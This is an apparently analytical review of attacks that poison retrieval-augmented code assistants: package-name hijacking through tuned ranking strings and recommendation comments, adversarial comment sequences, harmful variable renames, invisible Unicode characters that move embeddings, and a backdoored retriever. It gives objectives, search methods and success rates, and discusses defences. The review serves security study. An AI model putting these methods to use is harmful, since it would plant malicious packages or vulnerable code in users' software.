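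Older attacks on package names rely on a mistake by a developer or a language model. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) describes typosquatting, in which the attacker registers a misspelling of a popular package's name and waits for someone to type it, and slopsquatting, in which the attacker registers names that language models tend to invent. In dependency hijacking, the attacker chooses the name and gets the model to write it.

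### Writing the poisoned entry

The attacker adds two pieces of text to each document, one for the retrieval condition and one for the generation condition.

The first is a short string that raises the document's rank. Since the attacker does not know what victims will ask, they collect a large set of programming questions as proxy queries and run them through a retriever of their own. This matches each document with the questions that retrieve it. A search program then inserts a string at the end of a line and changes it piece by piece, keeping the changes that bring the document's vector closer to the vectors of those questions. For a document *D* with matching proxy queries *Q*<sub>D</sub> and an embedding model *E*, the search looks for the string Δ that maximises the average similarity:

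$$\Delta^* = \arg\max_{\Delta} \frac{1}{|Q_D|} \sum_{q \in Q_D} \cos\big(E(D \oplus \Delta),\, E(q)\big)$$

The symbol ⊕ means inserting the string into the document. The attacker has white-box access to their own retriever, which makes the search efficient, but the victim's retriever is a black box. The resulting string doesn't have to make sense. Ye and colleagues argue that gibberish arouses less suspicion than a readable message, though they did not test this on readers.

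The second piece is the recommendation, which appears as a comment just after the lines that import libraries. Ye and colleagues asked several language models to write reasons for preferring one package to another, such as better security or stability, because they expected models to find such text convincing. They translated the results into other languages and used a small local model to choose among them. If the package name *l* consists of the tokens *l*<sub>1</sub> to *l*<sub>n</sub>, the score of a suggestion *s* is the probability that the local model writes the whole name after reading the code and the suggestion:

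$$P(s) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t = l_t \mid \text{code}, s, l_{1:t-1})$$

The comment changes the document's vector and can lower its rank, so the attacker adjusts the ranking string again. Running the first search for longer did not have the same benefit.

### What the tests measured

Ye and colleagues chose languages whose programmers rely heavily on outside packages and can install them with one command. They built a knowledge base for each language from public coding datasets, including BigCodeBench and DS-1000 for Python. They used 80% of the queries as proxies and tested on the other 20%. The two groups shared no queries, but all the queries for a language came from the same dataset, so the proxies probably resembled the test queries more closely than a real attacker's would.

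The main retriever was a GTE embedding model, which put ten entries in the prompt. The attacker tuned the recommendations on Llama 3.2 3B, and the target generators were GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test queries about a library for which the generated code imports the attacker's package. Mentions in comments or explanations do not count.

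This is a cleaner measure of the attack's effect than the vulnerability rates in the previous section, because a model would hardly ever import an invented package by chance. But the tests only checked for the import statement and did not measure whether anyone would install the package.

The table gives the results for some of the 21 package names. The third column is the average number of poisoned entries among the ten in the prompt.

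| Library | How the attacker's name differs | Poisoned entries | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib (Python) | "safe" added | 7.42 | 67.7% | 9.7% | 27.4% | 25.8% |
| pandas (Python) | "v2" added | 6.87 | 36.0% | 38.4% | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| seaborn (Python) | "safe" added | 6.27 | 33.3% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| numpy (Python) | misspelling | 4.82 | 19.4% | 20.9% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
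| requests (Python) | misspelling | 5.25 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| scraper (Rust) | prefix added | 9.41 | 63.3% | 67.3% | 65.3% | 95.9% |
| serde_json (Rust) | "safe" added | 7.00 | 56.1% | 56.1% | 29.3% | 51.2% |
| moment (JavaScript) | prefix added | 2.26 | 9.3% | 11.6% | 4.7% | 14.0% |
| uuid (JavaScript) | "safe" added | 1.69 | 10.3% | 1.3% | 10.3% | 5.1% |

### Where "over 50%" and "0.01%" come from

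The paper's abstract reports success rates of over 50% for popular libraries such as matplotlib and seaborn, and success with as little as 0.01% of the knowledge base poisoned. These are separate results from different tests.

For matplotlib, the success rate exceeded 50% on only one of the six target generators, GPT-4o-mini, and ranged from 3% to 27% on the other five. For seaborn, Ye and colleagues tried five package names, and only one of them exceeded 50%, on two generators. The seaborn rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which implies that there were 15 test queries and that both results above 50% were eight successes. Across all 126 combinations of 21 package names and six generators, the rate exceeded 50% in 12, nine of them in Rust and none in JavaScript.

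The 0.01% comes from a separate test of matplotlib with DeepSeek-V3, in which Ye and colleagues varied the number of poisoned entries. The success rate began to rise once they poisoned more than 3% of the documents that mention matplotlib, which was 0.01% of the whole knowledge base. In the main test, the poisoned share was 0.15%, and DeepSeek-V3 still imported the attacker's package for only 27.4% of queries.

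Measuring the poison as a share of the whole knowledge base also makes the attack look easier than it is, because a poisoned entry about matplotlib competes mostly with other matplotlib entries. If 3% of the matplotlib entries made up 0.01% of the knowledge base, all of them made up about 0.33%, and the poison in the main test was nearly half that amount. This estimate is rough because the percentages are rounded. Still, supplying a large fraction of a system's entries on one of the most popular Python libraries is much harder than planting a few pages.

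### Retrieval and persuasion both matter

Ye and colleagues also compared the attack with simpler versions on GPT-4o-mini. For matplotlib, a version with one plain recommendation and no ranking string got 2.95 poisoned entries into the prompt and succeeded on 19.4% of queries. Adding a ranking string made with HotFlip, an older method of swapping tokens, raised those figures to 4.69 entries and 38.7%. The full attack reached 7.42 entries and 67.7%.

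Retrieving the poisoned documentation was rarely enough for the attack to succeed. When the team kept their own ranking string but replaced the readable recommendation with text from ReMiss, a method for breaking models' safety training, an average of 7.27 poisoned entries still reached the prompt, but the success rate fell to 8.1%. ReMiss tends to produce gibberish tuned to one model, which may have little effect on another.

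The paper overstates the advantage when it says that the full attack did substantially better for every package. The full attack tied with the HotFlip version on four of the 12 Python package names, and for scipy the plain recommendation did better by a single query, at 29.4% against 23.5%.

Retrieval probably also explains much of the difference between languages. Only about two of the ten entries in the JavaScript prompts were poisoned, compared with four to nine in Python and Rust, even though the poisoned share of the JavaScript knowledge base was larger. So the generators received far fewer recommendations in the JavaScript prompts. Ye and colleagues, however, attribute the low JavaScript rates to the language's flexible ways of importing packages.

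Retrieving more entries did not reliably help the attacker. With five, ten and twenty entries in the prompt, the success rates for matplotlib were 33.9%, 27.4% and 35.5%, and the other libraries showed no steady trend either. The paper labels these results as GPT-4o-mini's, but the ten-entry figures match DeepSeek-V3's almost exactly.

### Does the package name matter?

Attacks that used misspelt package names usually had little success. Even when poisoned entries for requests, a library for web communication, filled half the prompt, five of the six target models never imported the misspelt package. Ye and colleagues think the models were correcting the typo.

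*Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in an attack that uses a "skill", a file of standing instructions that a coding agent loads for every task, so the attack doesn't depend on retrieval. When the skill openly recommended the package, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B never imported a misspelling of `requests`, but it imported a name made by adding an ordinary word in 61% of one set of tasks. When Liu and colleagues optimised the instructions, the misspelling succeeded in 74%. Typo correction therefore makes the attack harder but doesn't reliably stop it.

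Ye and colleagues also suggest that models are more likely to use package names containing reassuring words such as "safe" or "robust", but their seaborn results don't support this. The most successful of the five names contained "malware" and averaged a 38% success rate across the six target generators, compared with 22% for the name containing "safe". With 15 queries per generator, the ranking could easily change if the test were repeated, but an openly alarming name clearly did not prevent the attack from working.

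Two of the Python names, including the misspelling of scikit-learn, contain a hyphen, which Python does not allow in an import statement. Unless the model replaced the hyphen, the program would stop with a syntax error, and the programmer would never see the missing-package error that is supposed to prompt them to install the package. A success recorded for those names may therefore not mean that the attack would work.

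### When the victim's system differs from the attacker's

The recommendations were less effective on models other than the one used to tune them. Llama 3.2 3B, the tuning model, imported the false matplotlib for 93.5% of queries, well above the rate for any target generator. Tuning on a larger local model usually helped. With GPT-4o-mini as the target, the average import rate over the 12 Python names rose from 33% to 42% when the attacker tuned on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and to 41% with a Code Llama model of the same size. But with the Qwen model, the rate for scikit-learn fell from 45% to 23%.

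Changing the retriever reduced the attack's success more. Ye and colleagues prepared the poisoned documentation with the GTE model, then tested retrieval with three other models. For scikit-learn, the success rate fell from 45% to 13% with one model and to zero with the other two. For pandas, it fell from 36% to 30%, 15% and 1%. The tests did not include a re-ranker, which the team acknowledges could weaken the attack further.

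With DeepSeek-V3, translating the matplotlib test queries from English into French reduced the number of poisoned entries retrieved from 7.42 to 4.90, but raised the attack's success rate from 27% to 42%. Chinese queries showed the same pattern, as did several other libraries. These results support Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the attack survives translation, but they also show that the number of poisoned entries in the prompt is a poor guide to whether the generator will follow them.

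### Who installs the package?

The attack does damage only if someone installs the package. Ye and colleagues assume that victims don't know the official names of the packages they need and don't read the retrieved documents, which many chat tools do not display by default. They also assume victims paste the code, install whatever package is reported missing in the error message, and run the program without inspecting the package. Each step is believable for a hurried beginner, but an experienced Python programmer would be more likely to wonder why a chart needed an unfamiliar version of matplotlib. No test measured how many programmers would follow these steps, so the share of victims compromised could be far below the ASR.

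Some coding agents install packages themselves, which removes most of these assumptions. The user doesn't have to recognise the name, paste anything or respond to an error. The agent still has to accept the package, and the user has to approve the installation if the tool requires permission to run commands.

*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) tested how well agents judge packages by asking nine combinations of model and agent software to set up a project whose own files contained a bad package name or another trap. Every combination caught obvious misspellings in at least 29 of 30 runs. When the name differed from the real one only in punctuation, Cursor's agent tried to install the package in 28 of 30 runs, while Claude Opus 4.8 never did. In three-quarters of the 91 runs in which an agent tried to install a wrongly named package, it noticed the problem only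 afterwards, when a malicious package would already have run its code. That code would run in the agent's own environment, where it could steal data or reach other systems (*PackMonitor*, 2026).

All nine combinations refused, in every run, to install a package that only an error message had suggested. The agents were suspicious partly because the project's documentation did not mention the package. This result may not apply to ImportSnare, because an agent hijacked that way would have read documentation recommending the package and written the import itself, so it would have less reason to be suspicious. Nobody has measured how often such an agent would install the package.

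Agents do install packages based on documentation alone. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes how researchers found company websites whose documentation for AI agents named packages that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of the names, and within an hour a machine at a Fortune 500 company had installed one of their packages. The companies had published the names themselves, so the researchers did not have to poison any documentation.

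## Can reference code without a vulnerability still make the output wrong or unsafe?

In the attacks described so far, a careful reader could in principle find the harmful part of a poisoned entry. Gadey and colleagues removed a safety check from a working function, and Ye and colleagues recommended the attacker's package in a comment. Two other attacks from 2025 leave much less to find, because their reference code works correctly and has no vulnerability. The generator still writes flawed code when given it.

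### Correct answers with an added sequence

*Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants* (2025) describes HACKODE, an attack on assistants that look up solutions on the web. The attacker takes a correct answer to a programming question, adds a short sequence of characters in a comment, and posts it where an assistant is likely to find it. Comments have no effect when a program runs, so the posted solution still works and keeps its safety checks. However, when the assistant uses it as a reference, the code it writes has a flaw, such as a buffer overflow or an incomplete input check.

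Suppose a programmer asks how to copy a line of text into a fixed-size block of memory. The posted answer checks the text's length first and rejects anything too long. A generator influenced by the sequence might reproduce most of that answer but leave out the length check.

To prepare the sequence, the attacker needs the correct code and the flawed version that the generator should write instead. A search program then looks for a sequence that makes the flawed version likely. If it tuned the sequence to a single prompt, the attack would be fragile, because the attacker controls only the posted answer. The user may phrase the question in many ways, the assistant adds instructions of its own, and its prompt template determines where the posted answer appears. The HACKODE team therefore trained each sequence on a varied set of queries, instructions and templates. In simplified notation, let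 *r* be the correct answer, *δ* the sequence, *y*<sub>flawed</sub> the code the attacker wants, and *B* a set of combinations of a query *q*, an instruction *u* and a template *t*:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta} \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{(q,u,t) \in B} \log P\big(y_{\text{flawed}} \mid t(q, u, r \oplus \delta)\big)$$

A sequence that works for one wording and fails for the rest gets a poor average, so the search favours sequences that work across many prompts. To run the search, the attacker needs white-box access to the generator, which anyone can have if the model is open.

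The search starts from a mixture of symbols and the code that distinguishes the flawed version from the correct one, so traces of the flaw may remain in the comment. The code that runs in the posted answer has no vulnerabilities, but the full text may still hint at one.

The team tested 35 questions from Stack Overflow on four open models, two general-purpose and two specialised for code. The attack succeeded on 118 of the 140 combinations of question and model, an average rate of 84.29%. On inputs the search had not used, the rate fell to 57.97%. The lower figure is a better guide to a real attack, because the attacker will rarely have trained on the victim's exact prompt.

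The team also tried putting the attack into variable names instead of comments, but the success rate was only 11.43%. A comment can contain almost any text, while a variable name has to be valid code, so the search probably had too few options.

The paper's abstract also reports a 75.92% success rate on "a real-world application". The application was ChatChat, an open-source program for building assistants that consult outside documents. The team added a tool for searching Stack Overflow, but it returned pages stored on the team's own machine. Poisoned answers didn't have to get past Stack Overflow's moderators or compete with other answers in a live search, so the test assumed the retrieval condition and examined only the generation condition.

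The 75.92% also seems to exclude sequences that had failed in the earlier test. For Mistral, one of the general-purpose models, 23 of the 28 sequences that had worked in that test also worked in ChatChat. That is 82% of those 28 but 66% of all 35 questions. If the same exclusion applies to the other models, the attack succeeded in ChatChat for roughly 64% of all combinations (0.84 × 0.76).

### Renaming things in a shared project

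An attacker can also leave the comments alone and change only names. *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) examines an attack in which a malicious contributor to a software project renames a variable or function that a colleague's coding assistant will later read. Renaming it consistently doesn't affect how the program behaves, but it can change the language model's output because the names are part of its prompt.

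The team demonstrated the attack on GitHub Copilot in a web application written with Django, a Python framework. The attacker changed one word in the name of a shared variable. When a developer then asked Copilot to complete a feature for searching questions, it put the user's text straight into a database command, which allowed SQL injection. With the original name, Copilot had used Django's built-in protection. The flaw appeared consistently over several sessions and persisted when the team moved the variable to another file and imported it. The team reported the problem to GitHub, which has since fixed it.

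This can happen without a conventional retriever, because coding assistants automatically gather code from the project and add it to the prompt. Štorek and colleagues surveyed seven assistants. All seven used other code from the file being edited, six also used code from other files, and two, Copilot and Cody, used code from other projects. None let the user view, limit or log what it had gathered.

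Automatic context gathering resembles retrieval in that software selects text the user may never have read, some of it by other people, and pastes it into the prompt without marking its origin. The altered code still has to reach the prompt and then change the answer. However, a retriever ranks entries by how well they match the query, while an assistant that gathers context may include code just because it is in the same file. An attacker who edits that code doesn't have to outrank clean entries, but needs permission to change the victim's project, which is far harder to get than an account on a public forum.

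The distinction is not sharp, because many RACG systems search the programmer's own repository, so a renamed variable could also reach the prompt through a retriever. The new name might also change how highly the retriever ranks the code.

### Searching for a harmful name

Most renames have no effect, so the attacker has to search for one that works. Štorek and colleagues assume that the attacker can run a local copy of the victim's assistant, work out which code it will gather, and test renames there before changing the shared project. The attacker has only black-box access to the generator, sending it prompts and reading its answers, along with token probabilities if the provider reveals them.

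The search uses those probabilities as a measure of the generator's confidence, because earlier work had found that models tend to be more confident when they are right. For a context *c* and an answer *y* of *m* tokens, the confidence *α* is the average log-probability of those tokens:

$$\alpha(c) = \frac{\log P(y_1 \mid c) + \log P(y_2 \mid c, y_1) + \dots + \log P(y_m \mid c, y_{1:m-1})}{m}$$

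The program first tries a random sample of single renames, with new names taken from other public code, and records the generator's confidence after each one. If any rename makes the answer fail, the search ends. Otherwise, the program combines renames, starting with those that gave the lowest confidence, and checks the answer after each addition. If no combination works, it draws a new sample and repeats the process, up to a limit on queries.

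Combining renames makes sense only if their effects add up. For two renames *g*<sub>i</sub> and *g*<sub>j</sub> that each lower confidence, the team expected the pair to lower it at least as far as the stronger of the two:

$$\alpha(g_i \cdot g_j(c)) \le \min\big(\alpha(g_i(c)),\, \alpha(g_j(c))\big)$$

Statistical tests on open models strongly supported this as an average tendency, which is enough to guide a search even if some pairs are exceptions. The method is called Greedy Cayley Graph Search, after the mathematical graph it uses to represent every possible combination of renames.

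### What the renaming tests found

The team tested eight generators on three sets of Python tasks. HumanEval+ has 164 short programming problems with tests, and MBPP+ has 378. CWEval has separate tests for whether the code works and whether it is secure. Each prompt contained the task and three solved problems picked at random from the same set, and the search changed names in those three.

An attack could succeed only on a task that the generator had solved correctly before the attack. A bug attack succeeded if the new answer failed at least one test, and a vulnerability attack succeeded if the new answer passed every functional test but failed a security test. This measure is better than the vulnerability rates from the earlier poisoning experiments because it relies on running the code instead of asking a language model to judge it, and it excludes tasks that the generator would have got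 wrong anyway.

The table gives the success rates with the confidence-guided search, except where marked.

| Generator | Bugs, HumanEval+ | Bugs, MBPP+ | Vulnerabilities, CWEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 (unguided) | 92.0% | 98.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT 4.1 | 81.8% | 40.7% | 50.0% |
| Codestral 22B | 78.7% | 99.4% | 62.6% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 90.7% | 99.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 85.7% | 96.4% | 64.0% |
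| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 99.9% | 54.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 76.0% | 84.5% | 55.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 50.6% | 75.4% | 23.1% (unguided) |

Štorek and colleagues report averages of 83.67% for bugs and 52.26% for vulnerabilities. Their headline figure of 73.20% is an average that weights the three task sets equally.

The vulnerability results come from very few tasks, many fewer than the bug results. Before the attack, every generator's score on CWEval was a multiple of 4%, which implies that there were 25 tasks and that each generator solved between 9 and 13 of them. GPT 4.1's 50% is therefore 6 tasks out of 12, and Claude's 40% is 4 out of 10.

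The average search for a vulnerability also took roughly 3,000 to 6,000 queries, compared with 20 to about 500 for a bug. An attacker would have to repeat the search for each function they wanted to corrupt.

The guided search was only slightly better than trying single renames at random. Its largest advantage on the bug tasks was 8.79 percentage points, for DeepSeek Coder 33B on HumanEval+, where random single renames broke 77% of the model's correct answers. Most of the attack's success therefore came from the number of attempts, and the generators' answers must often have been close to failing. If so, programmers who rename variables for ordinary reasons will occasionally cause the same flaws.

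### How much did the names matter?

A search that stops at the first failure can also succeed by luck. If the generator's answers vary at random, asking often enough will eventually produce a bad one whatever the names are. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt fails for reasons unrelated to the rename. The chance of at least one such failure in *n* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Štorek and colleagues set the temperature to zero in their main tests to prevent this. They note that Anthropic does not guarantee identical answers from its models even then, so chance may explain some of the Claude results, but probably not all of them. On CWEval, searches of thousands of queries found no failure in six of Claude's ten tasks, which would be unlikely if random failures were common.

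Chance is a bigger problem for another of their findings, that models are more vulnerable at higher temperatures. When the team raised Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B's temperature to 1.0, the attack's success rate on HumanEval+ rose from 51% to nearly 100%, with an average of only 70 queries per search. But even without renaming, a model that made random mistakes on 5% of attempts would err at least once in 70 attempts 97% of the time. The best check would be to ask the same question equally often with the original names. Without that comparison, the higher rate is weak evidence that renaming becomes more powerful.

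The prompt may also have increased the effect of the names, because it told the generator to follow the naming conventions and style of the surrounding functions and to reuse them where possible. Štorek and colleagues argue that their test was conservative, since real assistants supply more context and choose code relevant to the task. Both points are reasonable, and it is hard to say which matters more.

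These results seem to conflict with HACKODE's low success rate with variable names, but the two attacks had different goals. HACKODE had to find one change that would produce a particular flawed program across many prompts, while Štorek and colleagues accepted any failing answer to one exact prompt and could keep trying until they got one. An attacker who didn't know the victim's context would face a task closer to HACKODE's, and Štorek and colleagues acknowledge that a rename found in one context may not work in another.

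Some individual cases are still striking because the rename had no obvious connection with the flaw. After the team renamed a parameter in a function that saved results to a temporary file, GPT 4.1 wrote a separate function that redirected visitors and accepted any web address ending in the permitted name, including a different site whose name ended in the same letters. In another case, renaming a function led GPT 4.1 to omit a check for line breaks in text placed in a web page's headers, which let an outsider add headers. After the team renamed a function that built web addresses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 stopped escaping a user's name before displaying it, which allowed cross-site scripting.

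In all three cases, the new answer did what the user asked but had a missing or weaker check. In the Copilot example, by contrast, the variable's name was about how the application handled database queries, so it could plausibly have been a hint.

### Reference code that makes programs fail

Štorek and colleagues showed that correct reference code can lead to programs that don't work, but they had to search for a failure on each task. *Across Programming Language Silos*, a study of RACG across programming languages by Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025), gives more direct evidence of what happens when a knowledge base contains bad code. They applied four types of mutation (deliberate edits to code) to the solutions their system had retrieved, and measured how many of the programs it then generated passed their tests.

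| Language | Pass@1 without retrieval | Pass@1 with clean retrieval | Pass@1 with altered retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 59.05% | 95.31% | 39.41% |
| Java | 60.49% | 99.12% | 46.99% |

Clean retrieval raised the success rate in Python by 36 percentage points, and altering the retrieved solutions lowered it by 56. The poisoned system therefore did worse than a generator with no knowledge base, by 20 points in Python and 13.5 in Java. So in at least a fifth of the Python tasks, a generator that would have succeeded unaided failed when given a corrupted solution.

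At least 59% of the previously correct Python programs now failed ((95.31 − 39.41) / 95.31), as did at least 53% of the previously correct Java programs. These figures can be compared with attack success rates. They are lower than most of the rates that Štorek and colleagues found for bugs, but Zhu and colleagues did not need to search for an edit that happened to break each answer.

The models in the study had about 7 billion parameters or fewer and solved only about 60% of the tasks without retrieval. Their scores with clean retrieval were unusually high for models of this kind, probably because the knowledge base contained solutions to the test tasks. A model can then do well by copying a retrieved solution, but it is also likely to copy any errors in it. In ordinary use, where the retrieved code is only related to the request, both the benefit of clean code and the damage from altered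 code would presumably be smaller. Larger models might also detect more of the errors.

Zhu and colleagues altered the documents after retrieval, so the experiment did not test whether the retriever would have chosen the altered versions. A heavily edited solution might have ranked lower than a clean one. The result is best read as the effect of bad reference code once it has reached the prompt.

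Ordinary testing will expose many of these failures, but some occur only on a few inputs. For 49% of HumanEval+ tasks and 23% of MBPP+ tasks in the renaming experiments, at least one of the eight generators produced a faulty program that passed more than 90% of its tests. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 wrote a function for differentiating polynomials that failed only when the input list had a single item.

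### What can a reviewer of the source material catch?

To guard against poisoning, an operator might check every entry before adding it to the knowledge base. Running the code would probably expose many of Zhu and colleagues' altered solutions, but not HACKODE's answers or the renamed project code, because both work as intended. A security scanner would find no vulnerability in them either.

A person reading the entries would have a better chance of spotting HACKODE's attack than renamed code, since an optimised sequence is likely to look strange in a comment, and a filter for odd text might flag it too. Štorek and colleagues describe their renaming changes as natural because most of the altered code scored above 96 out of 100 on CodeBLEU, which measures similarity to the original, but a single nonsensical name barely affects that score. The search took its replacement names from unrelated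 programs, so a function that greets users could get a name unrelated to greetings. A reviewer might well object to such a name, though more likely as poor style than as an attack, whereas the Copilot rename would not have raised that objection.

More careful reading also can't establish whether a correct piece of code is harmful, because that depends on the generator and the user's request. A rename that breaks an answer from GPT 4.1 may have no effect on Claude, or on GPT 4.1 when the request is different. To find the harm, the reviewer would have to repeat the attacker's search by running the generator with the code in its prompt and guessing which request leads to a bad answer.

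Reviewers therefore have to examine the generated code as well, and automated tools help only partly. In *Hidden in the Comments*, openly insecure instructions led models to write vulnerable web code. The best automated screen missed about a third of the vulnerable programs, and conventional code scanners missed considerably more. Flaws caused by renaming may be even harder to detect, because they are often missing checks in otherwise reasonable code, and a scanner has to determine that a check was needed.

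## How do attackers get their code retrieved?

Štorek et al. and Zhu et al. put altered code straight into the generator's prompt. An attacker who relies on a retriever must also get the retriever to select the code. Gadey et al. did this by writing entries that closely matched the expected request, and Ye et al. by adding a tuned string to each document. Two other attacks interfere with the matching. RAG-Pull (Stambolic et al., October 2025) inserts invisible characters into the query, the malicious code or both. In VenomRACG (Li et al., December 2025), the attacker gives the victim a doctored retriever.

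### Moving a vector with invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every written character, includes hundreds of characters that are normally invisible. Some join emoji together or control the direction of text. Adding them to a sentence doesn't change what a human reader sees, but an embedding model that receives them produces a different vector.

If the attacker can alter only the code, they look for the version *p′* of a malicious entry that scores highest against the expected query *q*:

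$$p^* = \arg\max_{p'} \; s(q, p')$$

If they can alter only the query, the malicious entry *p* stays as it is. The search rewards versions of the query that are close to *p* and penalises those that are close to *r*, the clean entry that best matches the original query:

$$q^* = \arg\max_{q'} \; \big[\, s(q', p) - s(q', r) \,\big]$$

An attacker who can't see the knowledge base can write a plausible *r* themselves.

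Both searches use differential evolution. The program starts with random candidates, each a list of characters to insert and places to insert them. It combines parts of existing candidates to make new ones, and keeps a new candidate only if it scores better than the old one. The program needs only similarity scores, so the attacker doesn't have to see inside the embedding model, but must be able to get scores from the model the victim uses or one that behaves like it. The paper states that the attack transfers naturally between embedding models, but the team tested only one.

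An attacker who can alter both the query and the code doesn't need a search. They scatter the same invisible character through both, placing it only in parts of the code where it won't break the program, such as comments. The query and the code then have much in common that no clean entry shares. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) describes a related weakness, finding that repeating certain odd tokens in unrelated sentences can make embedding models rate the sentences as more alike.

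### What RAG-Pull achieved in each case

Stambolic and colleagues used three sets of tasks: 256 general Python tasks from the Python Alpaca dataset, 239 Java tasks, and 424 Python tasks from CyberNative, a security dataset. For the first two sets, the malicious code was a short program that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. For CyberNative, they chose four insecure snippets from the dataset. They used a Salesforce embedding model for retrieval and Codestral 22B to generate the code.

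The table gives the results when the system retrieved five entries. "Retrieved" is the share of queries for which the malicious code was among the five, and "in answer" is the share for which it was also in the generated code.

| Malicious code | Query altered: retrieved | In answer | Code altered: retrieved | In answer | Both altered: retrieved | In answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download and run a script (Python Alpaca) | 23.44% | 6.36% | 17.19% | 2.00% | 100% | 48.83% |
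| Download and run a script (Java) | 99.58% | 2.93% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 8.79% |
| Run user input as code (CyberNative) | 44.08% | 20.14% | 16.51% | 7.42% | 100% | 30.90% |
| Insecure password check (CyberNative) | 4.96% | 0.99% | 1.90% | 0.71% | 100% | 55.42% |
| SQL injection (CyberNative) | 2.13% | 1.66% | 3.03% | 0% | 100% | 54.72% |
| Unsafe deserialisation (CyberNative) | 1.90% | 1.36% | 3.06% | 0% | 100% | 44.34% |

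The paper's headline figures are retrieval of up to 100% and end-to-end success of up to 99.44%. Retrieval reached 100% only when the attacker altered both texts. The 99.44% may be a misprint, because the highest end-to-end rate in the detailed results is 98.44%, for Python Alpaca with both texts altered and the malicious code as the only entry in the prompt.

Altering only the code was the weakest method and never worked in Java. Stambolic and colleagues explain that the query still matches the clean entries as well as before, so the malicious code has to outrank them on its own. Altering the query moves it closer to the malicious entry and further from the clean ones. It's less clear why altering the query worked almost every time in Java but much less often in Python. The team suggests that the Java queries were shorter and more uniform, or that the embedding model had seen more Java in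 training.

Some of the lower rates are close to chance. The system searched only the safe snippets in each dataset, about 424 for CyberNative, where an entry ranked at random would be in the top five about 1.2% of the time. Three of the four CyberNative snippets did little better than that when the attacker altered only one text. The fourth did much better, but Stambolic and colleagues acknowledge that it already ranked highly for many queries before any alteration. A real knowledge base would contain far more clean entries, which would probably lower these rates further. The combined attack's rates should fall less, because the extra entries would not contain the shared character.

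The instructions to the generator also favoured the attacker. They told Codestral to trust the retrieved code and write nothing new, and for Python Alpaca and Java they required it to use every retrieved snippet. Even so, when the attacker altered both texts in Java, the malicious code appeared in 83.68% of answers if it was the only entry but in 8.79% if there were four others. Codestral evidently left out a script unrelated to the request, despite its instructions.

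In another Java experiment, the malicious code did fit the request. Stambolic and colleagues compared each query with a safe and a vulnerable version of the same function. The embedding model initially ranked the safe version higher for about 80% of queries. Adding two or three invisible characters to the query reversed the ranking in most cases, and with more characters the vulnerable version ranked higher about 80% of the time. The two versions were nearly identical, so a small shift could change which one ranked higher. A security scanner reported roughly twice as many high-severity flaws in the generated code as with normal retrieval. The attack changed the retriever's tendency to rank safe code higher and did not affect the generator's safety training, although the paper describes it as breaking the model's alignment.

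### Which embedding models are exposed?

RAG-Pull depends on the tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) explain in *TokSuite* that some tokenisers can represent any character as a sequence of bytes, while others replace unfamiliar characters with a single "unknown" token. Byte-based tokenisers preserve the differences between invisible characters, so embedding models that use them are vulnerable to the attack. Stambolic and colleagues name several older embedding models, including MiniLM and Sentence-BERT, whose tokenisers use the unknown token.

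They suggest that this would protect a model. That is plausible for the two attacks that need a search, because the attacker would have only one kind of token to work with. It is less certain when the attacker alters both texts, because the query and the code would then share many unknown tokens, which might still bring their vectors close together. The team did not test this.

Stripping invisible characters from queries and entries before embedding them stops the attack, because the malicious code then gets the rank it would have had without those characters. Some of them have legitimate uses, such as in emoji and certain scripts, but removing them should rarely matter in code search. An operator can also strip only the copy sent to the embedding model and leave the stored code unchanged.

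The characters are not always invisible either. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. Only 130 had no visible effect, and the paper warns that some of those may show up in other programs.

An attacker who can alter only the code, and who knows the query, can simply copy the query into the planted text. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) cites earlier work that found this performs about as well as optimising the text with full access to the embedding model. In a knowledge base of code, the copied query could pass for an ordinary comment describing the function. Invisible characters make more sense in the query, because the user would notice words added there.

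### Training a retriever to favour marked code

A backdoor is behaviour that a model's maker hides in the model so that it appears only when the input has a particular feature. *TrojanRAG* (2024) put one in a retriever for ordinary text. In VenomRACG, the feature is a common word such as "file", and the marker that raises a function's rank is an unusual word used as a variable or function name.

Li and colleagues started with CodeBERT, a model released in 2020, and trained it on 412,178 pairs of Python functions and descriptions. Wherever a description contained "file", they renamed something in the function to the marker. They left the other pairs alone and then trained the model in the usual way. For a query *q*<sub>i</sub> in a batch of *B* pairs, the training reduces this loss:

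$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{e^{\,s(q_i, c_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{\,s(q_i, c_j)/\tau}}$$

The loss is small when the query scores higher with its own function *c*<sub>i</sub> than with the other functions in the batch, and *τ* controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in score. Every query about files has a marked function as its correct answer, so the model can reduce the loss by learning to associate "file" with the marker. The training data doesn't need to contain vulnerable code for this to work, so searching it for vulnerabilities would not reveal the attack.

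The marker could have little effect on the model if the rest of the function already matched the description well. Li and colleagues therefore replaced the name whose removal changed the function's vector most, which made the marker a more useful clue. When they instead replaced the name whose removal changed the vector least, planted code reached the top five 16% of the time, down from 50%.

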